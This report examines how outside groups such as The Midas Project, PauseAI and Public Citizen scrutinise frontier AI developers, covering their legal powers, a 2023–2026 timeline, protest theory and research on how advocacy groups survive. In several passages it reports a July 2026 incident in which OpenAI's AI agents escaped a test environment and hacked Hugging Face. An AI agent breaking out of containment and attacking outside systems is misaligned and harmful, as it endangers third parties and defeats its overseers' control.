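# How civil-society scrutiny of frontier AI developers is sustained over time

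## Who scrutinises frontier AI developers from outside, and what powers do they have?

In civil-society scrutiny of frontier AI developers, outside groups check what the leading AI companies do, compare it with what those companies promised or what the law requires, and tell the public. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Those usually listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now the AI arm of SpaceX. Civil society means organisations that belong neither to government nor to business, such as charities, unions, campaign groups and community bodies. This excludes Elon Musk, whose lawsuit against OpenAI made many of that company's documents public, because he runs a rival developer. It also excludes state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, who are part of government and hold powers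 that no charity has.

A watchdog is an organisation whose main work is to check and publicise how a company behaves. A coalition is a group of organisations that act together on an agreed aim while each keeps its own leadership and funds.

Mobilisation means bringing many people into action quickly, by protest, petition, boycott or open letter. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes how a volunteer with the campaign group PauseAI helped organise an emergency protest after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Sustained oversight is slower and involves repeatedly checking the same company against stated obligations and keeping records. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter) on terms it had agreed with the attorneys general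 of California and Delaware. A year later the website *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company on those terms, subject by subject. Its writers had a basis for comparison because they had already sent California's attorney general a letter about OpenAI's board in May 2026.

### Four kinds of group

Document-based watchdogs work mostly from company policies, corporate filings and the safety reports released with new models. The Midas Project, an American non-profit, is the clearest example. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, wrote in the launch post, *Announcing The Midas Project and our first campaign*, that AI activists had so far tended either to write off self-regulation by companies or to demand a worldwide moratorium. He wanted to identify the least responsible companies and press them to catch up with the rest of the industry. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025) released its Seoul Commitment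 Tracker, which rated the safety policies of companies that had made commitments at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. The Tech Oversight Project was campaigning against big technology companies before it took up AI. It started in January 2022 to counter their lobbying in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *New Project Launched as 'Direct Counterweight' to Big Tech* (2022), and The Tech Oversight Project's *About Us* lists its methods as research, rapid response and "aggressive media tactics". In June 2025 the two organisations jointly published the OpenAI Files, a report with hundreds of sources on OpenAI's conduct and planned restructuring, which The Tech Oversight Project (2025) presented as a warning to lawmakers and regulators.

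Policy and legal advocates draft bills, write to officials and go to court. Encode, a youth-led organisation, is one example. Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, works on AI among many other subjects. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) does similar work from a privacy law perspective.

Membership and protest groups depend on people turning up. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI's *About Us* now lists a small international board and national chapters from Canada to Kenya. Stop AI, an American group that went through a leadership crisis in late 2025, has favoured civil disobedience at OpenAI's doors. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up the newest of the three, Pull the Plug, in Britain at the end of 2025.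 Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that they want citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops.

EyesOnOpenAI has the narrowest target of the coalitions because it focuses on a single company. Encode (2025) described it as a group of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and non-profit organisations that had written to California's attorney general about OpenAI's restructuring.

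The groups are sorted by main activity, but the categories overlap. The Tech Oversight Project lobbies as well as publishes, and Public Citizen sues. The August 2025 open letter to OpenAI, which contained seven questions for the company and had more than 100 signatures, was organised by The Midas Project, EyesOnOpenAI, and the people who led the drafting of an earlier letter, Not For Private Gain. One of those people was Encode's general counsel.

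### What the groups can do, and who has to act

None of these groups can summon a witness, fine a developer, or force it to disclose information or stop an activity such as training a model. To have any effect, they must influence either the developer itself or someone who has these powers.

Small groups rely on publishing because it needs no one's permission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a design in which companies write and disclose their own practices and government bodies verify the claims. Outside groups have no formal part in that scheme, but they can read what the companies publish.

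The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of human control. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, a Fortune article written with Beatrice Nolan, Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the documents for the major models released after that date. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so even a correct accusation leads to no penalty unless he does.

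Companies sometimes respond to publicity even when no official is involved, though rarely in the way the critic hoped. An early Midas Project campaign called on an AI coding start-up to test its system for dangerous capabilities. The company released an acceptable-use policy instead, and the group later conceded in a funding request to donors that the campaign had not been strong enough. In a more recent investigation, the group traced what it believed were paid posts by more than 80 right-wing influencers to the marketing firm Urban Legend. After the group sent the firm its findings, the firm appeared to change the link system that had revealed the campaigns, according to Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China*.

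**Petitioning a regulator** means asking an official to use legal powers that the petitioner lacks. OpenAI began as a charity, and California's attorney general polices charitable assets, so the groups wrote to him. Public Citizen wrote early, and its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* announced a second letter on the subject in 2024. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition met Attorney General Rob Bonta in May 2025 and sent a letter in June. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the coalition wanted him to have OpenAI's charitable assets valued and moved to a separate, fully independent non-profit. In September Public Citizen (2025) asked Bonta and his Delaware counterpart to reject a plan that would give OpenAI's non-profit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit business. In October the two officials accepted terms that left OpenAI's own foundation in charge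 of the new company. Petitioners can supply evidence and arguments, and can make it awkward for an official to stay silent, but they have no say in the settlement.

**Requesting public records** is of limited use for scrutinising AI companies because freedom-of-information laws cover government bodies. A watchdog can ask an agency for the letters a developer sent it, and can go to court if the agency refuses, but it cannot use these laws to request internal test results from the developer. Trade-secret exemptions further limit what a watchdog can obtain, and SB 53 exempts the safety-incident reports that companies file with the state from California's public records act.

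**Suing** is the closest outsiders come to compelling a developer, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents and change its conduct. *OpenAI Report Card* draws on documents that became public through the Musk case, including details of Sam Altman's personal stakes in firms that do business with OpenAI. But getting that far is difficult. In November 2026, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to restrain five frontier developers (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Under that California law, a private plaintiff must first show that it lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it spent resources countering a practice that threatened its existing mission. The ruling helps advocacy groups, but they must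 still prove both the spending and the threat. If they win, they can obtain a court order or the return of money, but not penalties.

Attorneys general who sue under the same statute do not have to show such a loss and can collect penalties. They can also issue subpoenas before filing a case. Bonta sued OpenAI four days after the non-profits did, over a July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

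Even official powers work slowly against a company that resists. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena in September before suing it. His complaint says the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has yet tested the allegations. Also in September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending when the non-profits filed their suit, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

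**Lobbying** depends on legislators to vote and, usually, on a governor or president to sign. In December 2025, Branch (2025), writing for Public Citizen, argued to a US House committee for worker, consumer and civil-rights protections. The same month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers that The Tech Oversight Project had supported throughout the legislative session. Groups also lobby to block measures. When the industry sought ten years of immunity from state AI laws, the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1, a result that AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, links to public outcry. It is unclear how much any one group contributed to that result.

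**Protest** works only when executives or politicians choose to act on it. On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI and Pull the Plug, which organised the march with other groups, wanted the heads of the AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in frontier development. In its press release that day, PauseAI (2026) pointed out that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said he would support one in principle. It also complained that the British government had produced no new AI safety law, "not even a consultation".

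### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The timeline begins with an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| May 2023 | Meindertsma founds PauseAI |
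| November 2023 | PauseAI protests at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | AI companies make safety commitments at the Seoul summit; PauseAI holds protests in thirteen countries |
| February 2025 | The Midas Project releases its Seoul Commitment Tracker |
| June 2025 | The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project publish the OpenAI Files |
| August 2025 | More than 100 signatories send OpenAI an open letter |
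| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI gives the attorneys general of California and Delaware its restructuring agreements |
| Late 2025 | Stop AI goes through a leadership crisis; Pull the Plug starts up |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| February 2026 | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others march in London |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
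| September 2026 | The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 |
| October 2026 | Eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI |
| 12 November 2026 | Four non-profits sue five frontier developers |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI |

### Four measures of durability

People who say that a group "lasted" can mean quite different things by it. Four of them are worth keeping apart:

1. The organisation still exists. It has a legal registration or a membership, and somebody answers for it.
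2. It is still active. It publishes, files, meets or marches.
3. It still has skills and records. People in it know the subject and the company's history, and they can find what earlier checks turned up.
4. It still affects decisions. A company, regulator, court or legislature does something differently because of it.

A group can pass one of these tests and fail another because each depends on something different. A group needs little more than paperwork to exist, so a dormant charity can keep its name and website for years, but activity takes people's time. The Midas Project was active in its first months, when it had less than $25,000, some volunteers and one full-time employee, Johnston. It launched a campaign, co-led a petition and built a platform to track changes in AI companies' safety policies. But Johnston held most of the group's knowledge, and the tracking platform was the part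 most likely to survive his leaving.

A coalition that formed around one official decision may issue no joint statements for months after the decision, while its member organisations keep their files, their contacts and the lawyers who know the case. Someone counting press releases could wrongly conclude that the coalition had ended. Scholars of social movements call such a quiet period abeyance.

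An organisation's effects on decisions can outlast it. The RAISE Act, for example, would still bind developers if the Tech Oversight Project closed. A group can also grow without any effect that an outsider could detect. PauseAI's London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, and the march eight months later drew about 300. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in the autumn of 2026, which sounds like what the marchers wanted, but it did so after its own agents had escaped, and it tied the restart to better safeguards.

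That makes the fourth measure the hardest to apply. The Midas Project accused OpenAI in September 2026 and California sued in November, but this sequence doesn't show that the accusation led to the lawsuit. Bonta's case centres on the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed itself and which made headlines around the world. He would very probably have investigated it even if no watchdog had existed.

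## How does a surge of protest differ from continuing oversight?

After the Hugging Face attack, over which California sued OpenAI, volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week. In the week of Coxon's warning, 681 people signed up, and PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin. The figures come from a Guardian report of early October 2026, which the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva reposted. Srednja.hr's Croatian article *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* also credits the 681 figure to the Guardian.

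A surge like that starts with news, so organisers can't choose the week, and many of the people who respond are new to the subject. Continuing oversight starts with an obligation and has to go on even when no journalist is interested. It takes fewer people than a march, but they have to stay long enough to know what the company said last time. Political scientists and sociologists have argued since the 1970s over whether a surge can turn into something lasting, and whether that would be desirable.

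### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked laboratories to pause for six months and work with independent experts on shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and Elon Musk both signed the letter, which eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures.

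No laboratory paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not offer this as a concession to the letter, which he said lacked technical nuance. Musk announced his own laboratory, xAI, in July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

The letter helped change what people talked about. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing and security, and in November the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT had been out for less than four months when the letter appeared, and politicians were already asking questions about it.

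The letter was close to useless as a basis for oversight because no company accepted its demand, so there was no promise to check afterwards. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were much less demanding, but companies had signed them, so The Midas Project could check each company against them. PauseAI took up the letter's demand on a more permanent basis.

### Why public attention falls

The economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public alarm about most domestic "crises" in America does not follow real conditions. Interest rises and then people get bored, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. His example was pollution. Gupta (2015) notes that the article came out soon after the first Earth Day, while concern about the environment was still rising, so Downs was writing about a decline that had not yet happened.

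The cycle has five stages. At first, some experts worry about a bad condition but the public doesn't. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can fix the problem fairly soon. In the third stage, they learn what the fix would cost and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest then declines because some people are discouraged, others feel threatened and the rest are bored. By this time, another issue has usually begun to alarm the public. In the final stage, the problem enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

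Downs thought that only some issues go through this. The likely ones hurt a minority much more than the majority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and have no lasting power to excite. AI fits the second description well. The third is doubtful, because AI keeps producing events. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who says coverage falls off after a shooting or a disaster unless something new brings journalists back. AI had a series of new events, starting with the July attack, followed by Coxon's resignation and then OpenAI's pause in training. PauseAI's weekly sign-ups went from roughly 50 to 100 to 681 over the first two of these. A group that recruits this way does badly in years when the companies have no accidents.

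A fall in attention is also easy to mistake for a change of mind. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, from the American research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed a decade of opinion polls on the environment. Pollution had largely vanished from the answers people gave when asked to name the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had held up. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, describes a similar gap for AI. He writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Sign-ups and marches are a poor measure of what people believe, because they reflect how much an issue matters to people that week.

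Downs's most useful point for oversight is that the institutions and programmes governments create while public interest is high almost always persist into the last stage of the cycle, after the public has moved on. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, 1985) tested the cycle against changes in federal organisations and found that organisational activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. If AI follows the same pattern, the groups have a short time to get a new office or reporting duty established, and it comes when they are busiest with marches and new recruits.

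One form of continuing oversight may have begun in October 2026. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body, held its first meeting that month and assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up mechanisms for reporting AI incidents. A working reporting system would keep producing records after the protests stopped, but it is unclear whether outside groups would have access to them.

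### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress picks some of an agency's work on its own initiative and inspects it for violations. With "fire alarms", it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's actions, object to them and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress itself. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress mostly preferred fire alarms, and that scholars who accused it of neglecting oversight had only police patrols in mind.

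Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. On patrol, they spend hours reviewing decisions that nobody minds. An alarm alerts them to cases where somebody is already unhappy, the complainant does most of the work of finding the problem, and the legislator who steps in gets the credit. Patrols have continued, though, and MacDonald and McGrath (2016) point to a body of research showing that committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies.

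The theory needs some adjusting to fit AI companies, because Congress can write rules for its own agencies much more easily than for a private developer. But it helps explain the division of labour. Few officials patrol the developers, so a group like The Midas Project does it instead and sounds the alarm when it finds something. Somebody had to remember what OpenAI had promised months before to notice that risk tiers were missing from its safety documents. The people who marched after the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, were responding to an alarm that had already gone off.

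A watchdog's complaint also needs an official to act on it. Hall and Miler (2008) argue that procedures in Congress can reduce the need for individual legislators to intervene in an agency's decisions but don't remove it, and that the procedures sometimes work only because a legislator intervenes. A protest can give officials a motive to act that a watchdog can't. MacDonald and McGrath observe that committees and their chairs use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents. A well-documented complaint gives an official evidence, and several hundred voters protesting outside give him a motive to use it. Without the protest, he can postpone dealing with the complaint.

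Officials must also decide which alarms to believe. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines when a legislator can learn from what others report. Roughly, an informant is more believable if the informant and the legislator want the same thing, if the informant has to give something up to sound the alarm, or if lying would bring a penalty. A watchdog that has published accurate findings for three years has a reputation to lose if it gets the next one wrong, while a crowd that gathered last week has no such record. Because the protesters gave up their Saturday, an official can tell that they care, but not whether the company broke a rule.

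### What a fast crowd lacks

Turnout at AI protests in London has grown since 2024. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* quotes a Wired reporter who found 20 or so PauseAI protesters outside the science ministry in May that year. The march of February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak, though Transformer adds that Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards. PauseAI's British branch led another march in November 2026, which the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak said drew "hundreds". That figure is too vague to show whether the rush of sign-ups in September made the November march bigger than February's.

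American crowds have been no larger. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. On 20 October, a non-profit called Irreplaceable held its "Freeze AI Now" walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses, and about two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a hostile article, had said beforehand that the organisers were planning walkouts at more than 100 colleges. KQED's figure combines cities and campuses, so it doesn't show whether they reached that target.

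Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who studied protests in Egypt, Turkey and New York, argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that the size of a crowd is a weaker sign of a movement's strength than it used to be. Organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent several months arranging buses, food, a sound system and money, drawing on networks that civil rights campaigners had built over the previous decade. By the time 250,000 people arrived, the organisers had worked through many disagreements and knew whom they could rely on. Social media lets a movement fill a square in days without most of that work, but the movement then misses the gains that come from doing it, which Tufekci calls "network internalities".

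The loss shows when circumstances change. In 2013 protesters occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul to stop the government from building on it. When the government offered to talk, the protesters had no accepted way to choose negotiators or decide together whether an offer was good enough. Tufekci calls the result a "tactical freeze", in which a movement keeps repeating the tactic that first worked because it has no way to agree on another. She also says that people in power look at a protest for signs that the movement has three capacities: to win the public over to its account of events, to disrupt normal business, and to remove politicians from office or change institutions.

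On that view, some of the best publicity of 2026 was little evidence of strength. A Pull the Plug member climbed on to a chair at a London AI conference and made a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram, according to the Guardian. That is some evidence of the first capacity but hardly any of the other two. The group had about 300 members at the time. On its web form for the 5 December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, recruits can offer to help with planning or taking action, outreach, art, film, fundraising, tech or running a university event. The options don't include following what a particular company does, although a volunteer could presumably put that under "other".

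The same Guardian report has a better example of recruits becoming overseers. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a hundred-year-old charity known for defending green belt land, grew from 400 supporters to 4,000 as companies planned at least 21 data centres in the country. Its new supporters have been studying cooling systems and the power grid, and sending freedom-of-information requests. The charity's director calls it "a campaign of nerds". Data centres need planning permission, so there are official documents to study and a public body that must answer requests. A frontier model needs no such permission, so someone who joins PauseAI has fewer documents to obtain. The charity's history must also have helped, since an organisation with long experience of planning disputes already knows what to ask new supporters to do.

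Two of the AI groups fit Tufekci's warning less well than one might expect. PauseAI could hold protests in three capitals within a week because it already had people there. Huck recounts that the volunteer who helped organise the emergency protest after Coxon quit had previously handed out leaflets, run media campaigns and given public talks, and had put her degree on hold to do that work. Irreplaceable changed tactics fast. It launched at the end of August 2026, led its walkout in October, and by 12 November its education fund had joined the non-profits' lawsuit in San Francisco. It had hired paid organisers from the beginning, and its founders included climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and unions. Those people had done their slow organising elsewhere. Three months is too short to judge what happens when a tactic fails.

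### The case for disruption

Tufekci assumes that a movement is better off with organisation, but Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward questioned this in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). The book studies four American cases: the unemployed workers and the industrial workers of the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s. Piven and Cloward concluded that the poor made their gains through disruption, and that the people who tried to build lasting organisations mostly hindered them.

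They argue that poor people lack the money and spare time to keep a large organisation going, and that their votes seldom decide much. Their bargaining power comes from refusing to cooperate. Workers can stop a factory and tenants can refuse to pay rent, which hurts the powerful people who depend on them. Such defiance is rare. It comes when a depression or some other upheaval disrupts ordinary life, and organisers can neither produce it nor make it last. While it lasts, those in power make concessions to restore order.

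Piven and Cloward argue that organisers waste periods of unrest. While workers strike and tenants withhold rent, organisers collect membership cards and form committees. They need funds and recognition to keep an organisation alive, and they seek both from officials and wealthy sponsors, who want the disorder to stop. Leaders therefore steer people from the street into meetings. When the unrest ends, the sponsors lose interest, and the organisation either collapses or survives because it no longer threatens anybody.

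Piven and Cloward had seen the welfare rights movement up close. They wanted it to get as many eligible families as possible to claim benefits, until the cost forced the government to reform the system. The leaders of the National Welfare Rights Organization preferred to build a membership. Membership reached a little over 20,000 in 1969 and then fell, and the organisation was bankrupt by 1975. Meanwhile, millions of families had joined the welfare rolls, most of them without joining any organisation. Piven and Cloward advised future organisers to push disruption as far as it would go and take concessions while they were on offer.

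In the autumn of 2026, within days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan to slow the pace of frontier development. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* noted that Altman, Hassabis and Musk also agreed to "pace the frontier". Three years of reports and trackers had produced nothing so dramatic, so a supporter of protest could fairly argue that a surge can achieve more than continuing oversight. But it is hard to credit the protesters with this, since the chief executives would have had the Hugging Face attack to worry about even if no one had marched.

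The protesters' own attempts at disruption have achieved much less. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, while another activist began one outside Google DeepMind in London. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, lists their press coverage and says that neither company responded. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn was jailed for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, and the Guardian believed she was the first anti-AI protester to go to prison for direct action. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets the companies portray their critics as criminals. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, finds a gap between the movement's talk of apocalypse and its openness to drastic measures.

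Piven and Cloward's theory can account for these failures. A hunger striker withholds nothing that Anthropic needs to train a model, but the company's engineers could withhold their labour. Astral Codex Ten mentions two efforts to organise them in September 2026, a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff across the major companies and an attempt to start a union focused on safety. Some employees had said they wanted to hold their chief executives to the promises those executives had just made. A strike by even a few hundred researchers would be disruption in Piven and Cloward's sense, and the strikers would also know whether the company had done what it said.

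The theory fits AI worst on that last point. A family knows whether its welfare cheque has arrived, and a worker knows what is in the pay packet, so they notice if the government or employer takes a concession back. Protesters outside OpenAI's office can't tell whether the company ran the safety tests it promised. Piven and Cloward thought that those in power withdraw many concessions once protest dies down. An AI developer could do so without anyone outside finding out, unless somebody had kept a record of the original promise and gone on checking. Disruption may well be the faster way to get a promise, but it doesn't provide the checking needed afterwards.

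The dispute is also about time. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a roundup that AI safety groups mostly wrote themselves, says that the window for slowing AI down is probably short but that grassroots work takes time. These two claims are hard to act on together. If the decisive period is the next twelve months, Piven and Cloward's advice looks better than it would if the industry needed watching for thirty years.

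### How many recruits stay

No group appears to have published how many of its 2026 recruits were still active a month or two later. The Guardian's figures count sign-ups, and a person who signs up may never come to a meeting. The calculation below uses invented retention rates, not estimates for PauseAI, to show why the missing number matters.

Suppose that a group gains 100 active members every week and keeps 95% of its existing members from each week to the next. Membership then follows a simple rule:

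members next week = 0.95 × members this week + 100

The group grows until the 5% who leave each week equal the 100 who arrive, which happens at 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 members. If one week brings 681 recruits, 581 more than usual, the extra people leave at the same rate as everyone else, and half of them have gone after about 13.5 weeks. After a year about 40 of them remain, and the group is almost back at 2,000.

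Raising weekly retention to 97% has a much larger effect in the end, because the settled level becomes 100 ÷ 0.03, or 3,333.

| | 95% stay each week | 97% stay each week |
|---|---|---|
| Settled membership with 100 recruits a week | 2,000 | 3,333 |
| Time until half of the 581 extra recruits have left | 13.5 weeks | about 23 weeks |
| Extra recruits still active after a year | about 40 | about 119 |

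Better retention increases membership slowly. A group of 2,000 that raises its weekly retention from 95% to 97% gains only 40 members in the first week, when a surge would have brought in 581. By the tenth week, each accounts for about 350 extra members, and after that the gain from retention keeps growing while the gain from the surge shrinks. To reach 3,333 members without improving retention, the group would have to keep finding 167 recruits a week instead of 100.

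People usually leave a group early or not at all, so real groups don't lose members at a constant rate. Those who joined out of sudden fear may leave sooner than those who had been thinking about the issue for a year. If 20% of the surge recruits left each week, half would be gone in about three weeks. How many stay depends a lot on what the group gives them to do. In September, Astral Codex Ten listed options for ordinary readers, including writing to a representative, joining PauseAI, giving money, and signing up for a march on Washington that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, will hold if 100,000 people pledge to come. Of these, only joining PauseAI is likely to lead to a meeting the following week.

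The Midas Project started small, which suggests that oversight might not need thousands of members. Forty people who stayed after a surge of protest would be plenty to read five companies' safety documents, if someone had spent the year teaching them to do it.

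## Which advocacy groups survived in earlier movements?

The Midas Project may manage with forty trained readers, but AI groups are too new for anyone to know how long one of that size usually lasts. Older movements give some idea. To learn from them, a researcher needs a list of groups compiled while they were all active, and has to check years later which ones still respond.

In 1988, as the Cold War was ending, Mary Anna Culleton Colwell surveyed American peace groups listed in a national peace directory. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, she and her colleagues tried to contact all 411 groups that had replied. Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*, reported that 57 had closed or stopped working on peace. They presumed another 33 defunct because nobody could reach them by phone and the post office returned letters to them.

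That is a loss of 22% in four years, but richer and poorer groups fared very differently. Colwell had approached every eligible group that reported a budget of $30,000 or more, and a random one in twenty of the rest. The table below shows the losses in each set, based on how many groups her team could still trace in 1992. The last row comes from *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009* (Kim 2012), which followed environmental groups in the state for seven years. The yearly rate is the constant rate that would produce the same total loss.

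| Groups | Period | At the start | Gone by the end | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace groups with $30,000 or more | 1988–1992 | 272 | 39 (14%) | about 4% |
| Smaller peace groups | 1988–1992 | 139 | 51 (37%) | about 11% |
| North Carolina environmental groups | 2003–2010 | 177 | 35 (20%) | about 3% |

Small groups made up most of the movement. If the 139 were typical of the roughly 7,200 small groups in the directory, the movement lost about 35% of its groups in four years. That estimate leaves out the start of the decline, when the directory shrank from 8,800 entries in 1986 to 7,700 in 1987. The Midas Project would have counted as a small group in its first months.

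### Why anger is not enough

John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that there are nearly always enough grievances to support a movement, but that the supply of money, labour, skills and contacts varies. Many sociologists had previously explained protest by how aggrieved people were. McCarthy and Zald's approach became known as resource mobilisation theory. They separated a social movement, which is a set of opinions in favour of some change, from the organisations that try to bring the change about. Public opinion can therefore stay the same while the organisations run out of money.

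McCarthy and Zald distinguished between supporters who would benefit from the change and "conscience constituents", who give time or money without expecting to gain. Rising middle-class incomes after the Second World War produced more conscience constituents, so a few paid professionals could run a campaign on donations from strangers. But donors who have never met each other easily switch to another cause. McCarthy and Zald therefore predicted that groups relying on them would have unsteady incomes, and expected older, established organisations to survive a decline better than new ones.

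A movement's resources can include existing networks as well as money. Jo Freeman, who modelled how movement organisations choose their strategies, points out that black community leaders in Montgomery, Alabama, organised the 1955 bus boycott through the churches. A new group would have had to build such a network first.

### What predicts survival

Three studies are most directly relevant to this question. Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo (1995) used the 1988 peace survey to compare groups that later closed with those that survived. Debra Minkoff (1993) studied national women's and racial-ethnic organisations between 1955 and 1985 using event-history analysis, which estimates a group's risk of closing at each point in its life. Walker and McCarthy (2010), in *Legitimacy, Strategy, and Resources in the Survival of Community-Based Organizations*, studied the survival from 1990 to 2004 of groups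 that organise people on low and moderate incomes.

Older groups are generally more likely to survive. A new group has few contacts, outsiders don't yet trust it, and its members are still learning their jobs, a set of problems sociologists call the "liability of newness." Walker and McCarthy found that age helped survival. But some researchers find that initial money and enthusiasm keep groups alive just after their founding, so getting through the first year may prove little about whether a group will last. *Paradise Lost* (2009), a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, reports strong evidence both that communes became less likely to fail as they matured and that they later weakened with age.

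Walker and McCarthy found that every type of funding they measured helped groups survive. Outside funding had a considerable effect, and raising even a small amount from ordinary supporters also helped a good deal. It is less clear how widely this finding applies. *Explaining the Survival of Poor People's Social Movement Organizations*, an earlier conference paper by the same two sociologists (Walker and McCarthy 2005), drew its data from the files of successful applicants to a large American funder. If the later study's sample came from the same files, every group in it had already won a grant.

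Studies disagree about whether paid staff help a group survive. Edwards and Marullo expected professional groups to live longer, but Kim reports that they found the opposite among small local peace groups, where moderately professional groups died more often than all-volunteer ones. Neither Minkoff nor Walker and McCarthy found a significant link between staff numbers and survival. One explanation is that a tiny group can go dormant at almost no cost until it hires somebody and has to cover a salary every month. Kim analysed 76 all-volunteer groups in North Carolina separately from 101 with paid staff and found very different predictors of death. Advice that suits a watchdog with employees may therefore be wrong for a local PauseAI group.

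The scale of the groups studied may also explain some of the disagreement. Edwards found that 71% of American peace groups were local and about 7% national, according to *The Organizational Demography of Japanese Environmentalism* (2016). Minkoff studied national organisations, so her results describe a small share of the groups in a movement.

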